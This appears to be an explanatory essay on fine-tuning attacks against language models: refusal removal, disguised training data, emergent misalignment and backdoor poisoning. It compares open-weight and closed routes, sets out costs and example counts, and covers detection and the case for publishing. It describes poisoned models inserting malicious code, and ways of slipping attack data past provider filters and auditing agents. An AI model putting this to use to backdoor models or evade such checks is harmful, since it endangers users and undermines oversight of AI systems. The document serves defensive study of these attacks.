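| Removing refusals with openly harmful data | Low: a few examples are enough | Under $0.20 to about $245 in 2023 | Probably, if the data gets through, because safety training alone does little to resist it | Usually: OpenAI has filtered such data since late 2023, and the later test looks for its effects |
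| Removing refusals with disguised data | Moderate to high: the attacker has to adapt a method and check that the answers are still competent | About the price of an ordinary job, which averaged $120 in one study | Probably: one version worked on GPT-4o in 2025 | Often not: several versions have passed |
| Causing emergent misalignment | Low: suitable data is already public | About the price of an ordinary job | Yes for GPT-4.1, unknown for GPT-5, Gemini and Nova | Often not: flawed code and bad advice have passed |
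| Planting triggered behaviour | Moderate for a simple habit, high for reliable sabotage | One or more ordinary jobs | Yes for insecure code on GPT-4o, unknown for complicated sabotage | Rarely: the test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger |

Published research adds little to the attack of training a model on examples of compliance. An attacker hardly needs a paper to think of it, and could learn cheaply by trying it that a few examples are enough. The main obstacle is the provider's filter.

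The hard part of covert malicious fine-tuning is coming up with the idea, so the 2024 paper by Halawi and colleagues gave attackers a method they might not have found themselves. Defenders also learned from it what to look for. Monitors built by Davies and colleagues greatly reduced the attack's success rate, and the auditing agent detected both versions it was given. An attacker who copies a published method may therefore fail if the provider has acted on the same paper.

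A published attack can also be hard to detect but not much use to a customer. The auditing agent caught subliminal learning less often than any other attack. But Egler and colleagues think fine-tuning customers are less likely to choose it, because they may first need a misaligned model of the same architecture to write the training data.

The public dataset of insecure code would save an attacker from writing 6,000 examples, but the attacker couldn't choose how the resulting model misbehaves. Honest customers probably gain more from this research, because they learn from it that bad data on one subject can spoil a model's answers on others.

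Papers on backdoors give the attacker a rough idea of how many examples to start with, which could help them avoid a few failed fine-tuning jobs. But the attacker still has to do the rest of the work. A contractor who wants an insurer's assistant to recommend a particular repair firm, for example, has to write conversations about repairs, decide when the model should name the firm, and test the model on many different questions. The published numbers also may not apply to the contractor's model, since GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did to learn the same kind of behaviour.

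*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on LessWrong, argues that published poisoning attacks generally rely on cheap supervised fine-tuning, and that a model poisoned so crudely would probably never reach production. This is reassuring when someone other than the attacker decides whether to use the model, but it doesn't help the users of an application the attacker owns.

AI assistants may eventually help attackers with little skill more than papers do. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, planted a backdoor in a model with 8 billion weights by editing ten of its neurons (small units of the model's calculation), without retraining it. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, he had asked Claude to investigate whether this was possible, and Claude reportedly discovered much of the technique on its own. A fine-tuning customer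 can't use this attack because it requires direct access to the weights. But if an assistant can help an expert invent an attack, it could probably help a beginner adapt a published one, unless its safeguards prevent this.

### Ten examples and an open-weight model

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed how easy it is to put a backdoor in an open-weight model. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that she began with a harmless test, training a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another even when the user told it not to.

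That worked, so she tried a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The whole process cost under $100 and took about an hour.

The Digital Trends report doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so "reliably" is hard to interpret. Ten examples is fewer than the 50 to 90 used to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, but the two experiments tested different behaviours in different models. Public code contains many insecure programs, so a model trained on it may be easy to teach to write insecure code.

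Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models also tended to be more prone to emergent misalignment. But model size made almost no difference in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, so it may matter for some kinds of training and not others.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar experiment on more models, which put backdoors in five open-weight models with different architectures. For each model, the researcher trained one small set of additional weights and left the original weights unchanged. The models then added potentially malicious code whenever they had to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task tested. AISLE is a security company, so it has a commercial interest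 in reporting such dangers, but its result agrees with the academic experiments.

None of these attacks had to get past a provider's safeguards, because someone who retrains an open-weight model on their own or rented computers faces no data screening, pre-release testing or request logging. Cost is no obstacle either, since Paxton-Fear spent less than the average cost of a job in the auditing study.

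### The gap between open and closed models

A closed model would be worth the extra trouble if it were much more capable. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several benchmarks. Customers could use those two closed models but not fine-tune them.

The closed route compares less well when only the models that customers can fine-tune are counted. If Kimi K3 is close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for GPT-5, it is probably stronger than any OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune. Closed models have improved since July, but an attacker can't fine-tune GPT-6 Astra.

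Benchmarks don't measure how much a model would help with a crime. Few individuals could afford the hardware to retrain and run a model as large as Kimi K3, so many attackers would choose a smaller, less capable open-weight model. A closed model that they could fine-tune might still be stronger than the smaller one. The most likely example is Gemini 3.5 Flash, if Google allows them to tune it.

### What the closed route still offers

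An attacker who wants to harm other people may gain more from the provider's reputation than from the model's ability. A company might reject a contractor's assistant if it is built on an unfamiliar downloaded model, but accept one that runs on OpenAI's or Microsoft's service, which its security staff may already have approved. Clients can infer something about the base model and the hosting from the provider's name but very little about what the contractor trained the model to do, and a busy client may miss that distinction.

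Hosting is a smaller advantage. The attacker doesn't have to buy hardware or keep a server running, and the tuned model is available through the same service as the provider's other models. But an attacker could also get convenient hosting for an open-weight model, since companies rent it out and Microsoft lets customers fine-tune several such models on Foundry. The host would then have some power to intervene.

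The closed route also prevents the victim from examining the weights. How much this matters depends on whether an investigator could learn anything useful from them, which is disputed. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that investigators can currently learn very little, because specialists can't take a model apart and work out everything it does, as they can with an ordinary program. Semgrep compares the problem to a demonstration the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. He altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, so that it secretly added a backdoor to the programs it built and to later versions of itself. Nobody could have found the backdoor by reading the source code. In the same way, a model can inherit a flaw from an earlier stage of its training.

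*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, disagrees. It points out that detection methods need access to the model, which any auditor has when the weights are open. It cites probes that distinguished Anthropic's sleeper agents from normal behaviour almost perfectly. It also notes that a malicious version of an open-weight model is a new file with a different digital fingerprint, so people who check that they have the original release are safe from it. Users of a closed service can't make that check, because the provider could change the model without telling them.

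Both arguments are partly right. A buyer who has the weights can try methods that a closed service rules out, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. But a scanner that finds backdoors researchers planted themselves may still miss an unfamiliar one. The fingerprint check also can't help a client who hired a contractor to change the model, because the file would change even if the contractor were honest.

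A contractor who puts a backdoor in a closed model therefore prevents the client from examining the weights, but the provider can still examine them. The provider also has a record of the fine-tuning data and can withdraw the model.

An attacker who wants help with a crime has good reason to choose an open-weight model, because a provider's name doesn't help someone who is the model's only user. A contractor or employee may have no choice, since the client or employer usually chooses the service. Research on fine-tuning APIs therefore adds most to the power of people who are already trusted to work with a closed model. Far more people could retrain an open-weight model, but Semgrep said in July that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used one.

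### The case for publishing attacks

Published attacks give defenders something to test against. Egler and colleagues built their test set from them. Without the earlier papers, they would have had to invent their own attacks, and a test built that way is usually too easy. They say in their ethics statement that they reproduced the attacks only to evaluate their defence, reveal no new ones, and don't encourage malicious use of fine-tuning services. They also released the agent's code.

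Researchers have also warned providers before publishing, as Qi and colleagues did with OpenAI. OpenAI added filtering after seeing Zhan and colleagues' results, which is the clearest case of a provider changing its checks in response to research on fine-tuning attacks.

Anthropic, which took part in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, acknowledged that publishing the results might encourage attackers, but judged that the benefits were greater because poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This holds for fine-tuning, where the provider receives the customer's whole file before training. The defender's advantage shrinks if the customer can revise a rejected file and resubmit it, and it disappears if the provider doesn't look for the attack.

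Companies that sell AI models publish this kind of research themselves. OpenAI researchers reported that a customer could cause emergent misalignment by training a model on answers that were merely incorrect. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, described in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run malicious code. These companies evidently think customers need to know about the risk, even though attackers can read the same posts.

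### The case for restraint

A ready-made dataset helps an attacker more than a description of the attack does. An attacker who has only read that training on insecure code can misalign a model still has to write thousands of flawed answers. With the dataset, they only have to upload it, and they skip much of the trial and error because the researchers have already found a version that works. This helps most with disguised attacks, which take the most skill to build.

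Fixes can also take a long time. In ordinary software, researchers usually report a flaw privately, the maker repairs it, and the details are published afterwards. That works when the maker can write a repair within a few months. Qi and colleagues described their obedience attack in October 2023, and it was one of eight attacks that still got past existing defences when Egler and colleagues tested their agent in 2025. Dubiński and colleagues could still train models on insecure code through OpenAI for a paper published in 2026, a year after the original finding, though OpenAI may have exempted their account from some checks. Better screening of single examples may never stop the attack by Davies and colleagues, however long publication is delayed.

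Even publishing a defence can help attackers. An attacker who wants to mislead the auditing agent can practise on the code that Egler and colleagues released. A provider can reduce this problem by keeping its own version of the agent private, giving it different instructions and a stronger model, and adding checks on the weights, which customers can't run.

The case for publishing seems stronger for findings than for complete datasets. Providers, buyers and honest customers need to know that a few examples can plant a backdoor, but knowing how few are needed gives an attacker only a starting point. For disguised attacks, researchers could describe the weakness publicly and share working data only with providers and outside auditors who agree to protect it.

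Restricted sharing would make independent checks harder, though, and fewer outsiders can run them now that OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers. Semgrep wants independent auditors to have access to a model's data, filters and training stages. If providers agreed, researchers could keep more of their attack data private without leaving providers to judge their own fixes. Until then, a public dataset is one of the few things that let researchers who still have accounts repeat an earlier attack and report whether it works.
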